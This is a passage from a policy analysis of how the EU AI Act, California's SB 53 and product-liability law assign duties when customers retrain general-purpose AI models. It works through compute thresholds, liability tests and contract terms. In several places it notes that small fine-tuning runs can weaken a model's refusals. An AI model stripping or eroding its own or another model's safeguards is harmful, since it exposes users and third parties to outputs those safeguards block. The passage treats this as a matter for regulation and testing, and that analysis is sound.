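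The guidelines' "indicative criterion" for a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, a fixed threshold applies instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

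The European Commission's *General FAQ* states the rule more rigidly, saying that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third line. The difference matters when a customer uses a small training run to remove a model's refusals. That could well change the model's systemic risk significantly, which is the test in the guidelines, but it would use far less computing than the one-third line requires. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

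The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). No change to the one-third criterion seems to have been published, though the Commission has said its approach may change as the market develops.

### How far below the line deep customisation falls

A common rule of thumb gives the computing needed for training:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

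Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token, and in many large models they are only a fraction of the total. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Take a closed model with 100 billion active parameters whose original training used 10²⁵ operations. A customer retrains it on 200 billion tokens, the amount Thomson Reuters used:

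6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (200 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²³ operations

That is 1.2% of the computing used in the original run. The customer would need about 28 times as much data, or 5.6 trillion tokens, to reach the threshold. By the same calculation, the legal software company's five billion tokens would be 0.03%. The experiments that weakened refusals used far less. A dataset of 1,600 examples with 500 tokens each would take about one 20-millionth of the original computing.

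The threshold is therefore a very poor indicator of whether a model has become less safe. It also barely distinguishes LoRA from full-parameter training, since LoRA uses roughly two-thirds as much computing on the same data.

Some builders do cross the one-third threshold. If Cursor used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the Kimi base, it used roughly nine times the threshold amount and would count as a provider if it offers that model in the EU. Reinforcement learning could put others over the threshold too. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training may have made up 40% of the computing behind OpenAI's o1. At that share, a customer who did all the post-training on a base model would have used two-thirds as much computing as the pretraining.

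Under the fallback figures, a customer can become the provider of a modified closed model simply because the original provider kept its training compute secret. Suppose the original run took 8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under the systemic-risk threshold, and the customer's run took 1.2 × 10²³, or 1.5% of that. If the provider keeps its figure secret and the customer can't estimate it, the customer's limit drops to 3.3 × 10²², and the customer has used more than three times that amount. Any customer planning a large run should ask for the original compute figure in writing.

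Another weakness is that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications add up. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes this and advises companies to keep a running total. A customer who repeated the 1.2% run every month would pass a third in total after 28 months.

### Which company has which duties

The table shows how the duties divide if the customer counts as the one who modified the model.

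| Situation | Original provider | Company that modified the model |
|---|---|---|
| Below the line | Keeps its duties, probably including those for the modified version | None as a model provider, unless its branding makes it one |
| Above the line, no systemic risk | Keeps its duties for the original | Technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data, all limited to the modification |
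| Above the line, original has systemic risk | Keeps its duties for the original | The same, plus notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model |

The first row matters most because nearly every customer falls into it, but it is also the least certain. Orrick notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specifies who must keep a lightly modified model compliant. This implies that the original provider must, even though the Act does not require customers to tell the provider what they have changed.

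Orrick sees an exception when the customer puts the modified model on the market under its own name. Hacker and Holweg agree that this should make the customer a provider, but they would let a company avoid that status by giving the model an invented name unconnected with its own. Most application builders sell under their own brands, so a broad reading of this exception would make many of them providers. It would also make safety duties depend on the product's name, which seems a poor guide to who can prevent harm.

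With hosted training, it is unclear whether the customer even counts as the one who modified the model. In a footnote to its guidelines, the Commission leaves this to case-by-case assessment but suggests that an important factor may be "who has the control over the model's weights", giving fine-tuning through a provider's service as an example. When a customer trains a Nova model, Amazon keeps the weights, so the Commission could treat Amazon as the modifier even though the customer chose the data. The one-third threshold would then not apply, because the guidelines treat further development by the provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. Amazon would have to keep its documentation up to date for the customer's version and, if the model had systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

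The guidelines also date a model's lifecycle from the start of its main pretraining run and don't count later stages as new models. A provider that sells access to an early checkpoint therefore probably can't argue that its duties cover only the finished, safety-trained version.

Amazon encourages customers to work out their own legal position. On AWS's blog, Khodjaev presents a tool that measures the computing used in fine-tuning and produces records for an audit. The guide says companies "must determine" whether they have become providers (quoted from HKU SPACE AI Hub's repost, *Navigating EU AI Act requirements for LLM fine-tuning on Amazon SageMaker AI*). This advice is sensible for a customer who trains an open-weight model on Amazon's machines, but less clearly right for a Nova customer, who doesn't hold the weights.

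A weight transfer is simpler, because if Apple does hold a copy of Gemini, Apple is plainly the one modifying it. Hacker and Holweg argue that distillation by another company generally creates a new model, and that whoever made it has the full set of duties. By that argument, Apple would have those duties for the smaller models it distils.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for neglecting them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

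The €15 million figure exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with sales below €500 million, so a builder with sales of €100 million could in principle be fined 15% of its sales. A company of that size has a strong reason to stay below the one-third threshold or to leave the weights with the provider.

The Commission seems likely to start with the large providers. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that officials have mostly relied on technical talks with companies and expect to use formal powers when those talks fail. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. There is no sign yet of a case about a model that a customer retrained, so it is unclear how the Commission would apply its footnote on control.

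### California and the federal government

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the EU's test for modifiers, this threshold is cumulative. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

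In the worked example, the total would be 1.012 × 10²⁵ operations, about a tenth of California's threshold of 10²⁶, so the law would not apply. A model that had already passed the threshold would stay covered after any modification. A customer's run would change whether the law applies only if the model was just below the threshold. For example, adding 1.2 × 10²³ operations to a run of 9.99 × 10²⁵ would bring the total above 10²⁶.

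The total computing used to train and fine-tune a model determines whether the law covers it, but that total alone doesn't determine which company is responsible for it. A California State Assembly committee described the bill as a light-touch transparency measure for developers who use an extraordinary amount of computing. A company that adds 1% to the computing in another company's training run hardly fits that description, so the duties most likely stay with the original developer.

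The law is also aimed at disasters, and a false report of a fraud conviction falls far short of the harms it covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the covered risks, which include contributing to death or serious injury for at least 50 people, damage of $1 billion, and expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a separate rule for fine-tuned models. It would have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That threshold is 250 times the compute used in the example, so it too would have missed almost all customisation.

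Federal policy offers no guidance on who is responsible for a modified model. In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to leading models, but The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release details of it, so it is unknown whether a customer's retrained version of a tested model would need a new test. If it did, the process would be very slow for a customer who retrains every month.

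### Who pays for the harm

Compensation in Europe depends partly on the revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software and AI. Member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive applies to death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. A person falsely accused of fraud in a model's output would have to rely instead on national tort law, which generally requires companies to take reasonable care not to harm others.

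Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product "outside the control of the original manufacturer" and then sells it becomes a manufacturer itself. That wording fits a weight transfer well. With hosted training, the provider runs the training and stores the result, so an injured customer could argue that the modification happened within the provider's control. Hacker and Holweg note that the original manufacturer remains liable for a defect caused by a substantial modification within its control, even one made after the product's release. A provider that hosts training may therefore find it harder to pass liability to the company modifying the model than one that hands over the weights.

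The directive also limits a new manufacturer's liability to the part of the product that it changed. This limit works for a car with new brakes, but it is harder to apply to a fine-tuned model. A LoRA add-on is at least a separate file, whereas full-parameter training changes every part of the model.

Hacker and Holweg propose to divide liability by cause. Investigators would give the original and modified models the same prompts. If only the modified model produces the harmful answer at a statistically significant rate, the customer would be liable. If the original does so as well, the provider would be liable. If both companies contributed, the victim may be able to claim the full amount from either.

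This test is practical but could be harsh on honest customers. If harmless data weakened the model's refusals, as Zhang and colleagues' database queries did to GPT-4.1, a simple comparison of the two models would put all the blame on a customer who had done nothing careless. The provider would know much more than the customer about how easily its safety training breaks. Hacker and Holweg do allow for claims against a provider that fails to guard against foreseeable alterations or to warn about known limits. Published experiments have shown for several years that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a provider could hardly call this unforeseeable.

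The test also requires that someone has kept the original model. In hosted training, only the provider has it, and providers retire models regularly. A customer would be wise to insist that the provider keep the exact starting checkpoint for as long as anyone could bring a claim.

### What the contracts can settle

The two companies can agree by contract which of them ultimately pays, but a victim can still sue either one, and a regulator can still fine whichever it considers the provider.

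Orrick advises providers to require prompt reports of any fine-tuning, enough documentation to meet the Act's requirements, and a right to audit the customer. It also recommends limits on what the customer may change and an indemnity, a promise to repay the provider for fines that the customer's breach causes. An indemnity is worth only as much as the customer can pay. If the Commission imposed the maximum fine of 3% of turnover on a provider with €50 billion in turnover, the provider would owe €1.5 billion, and repaying that amount would bankrupt most application builders.

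Amazon's published conditions for Nova cover some of this, including export, testing and suspension for suspected misuse. OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor shows that a builder can also lose access when its owner changes. A builder with a fully retrained model on a provider's servers would lose more from such a decision than one that only buys answers, so it should negotiate what happens to the model if the builder's ownership changes.

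Audit rights and indemnities for the largest customers are probably in private agreements, so it is hard to say whether Amazon or OpenAI protects itself better. Audit rights may matter even when the provider hosts everything. Amazon, for example, holds the weights but would need the customer's agreement to inspect private scoring code.

### Control over the weights or ability to test

One view is that whoever controls a model's weights should be responsible for keeping it safe. That party can act when something goes wrong, and a regulator can usually establish who it is. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 2013, when it held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them, because it could then act.

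This rule would discourage hosting, the safer arrangement, because a provider could avoid its duties by handing over the weights.

The alternative is to give the duty to whoever can test the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that this is difficult because companies that modify a model may lack the access or information to find the risks they have created, while the original developer is unlikely to predict every modification. Williams et al. expect that rules on original developers will be necessary, along with duties for modifiers where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

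Predicting what a customer might do matters much less when the provider hosts the training, because the provider has the finished weights and can test them before anyone uses them.

Hacker and Holweg propose that the provider test the original model in general conditions and the customer test the modified one in its intended setting. They would also treat a customer as a provider, regardless of how much computing it used, if a structured review of likely consequences found a major new risk. This is better than relying on the one-third line alone, but a review of the database queries would have found nothing to worry about. Their division of testing also leaves a gap. The legal software company can judge whether its model cites real cases, but it has no experts in biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the provider's tests of the original model are weak evidence of how the retrained version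 behaves.

For hosted training, responsibility is better divided by type of risk. The provider should test each finished model for refusals and dangerous abilities. The builder should be responsible for the data it supplied and test whether the model works properly for its users. After a weight transfer, the partner has to run both sets of tests, since only it has the final weights. The provider should still have to supply its tests for dangerous abilities and refuse to transfer the weights to a company that can't run those tests.
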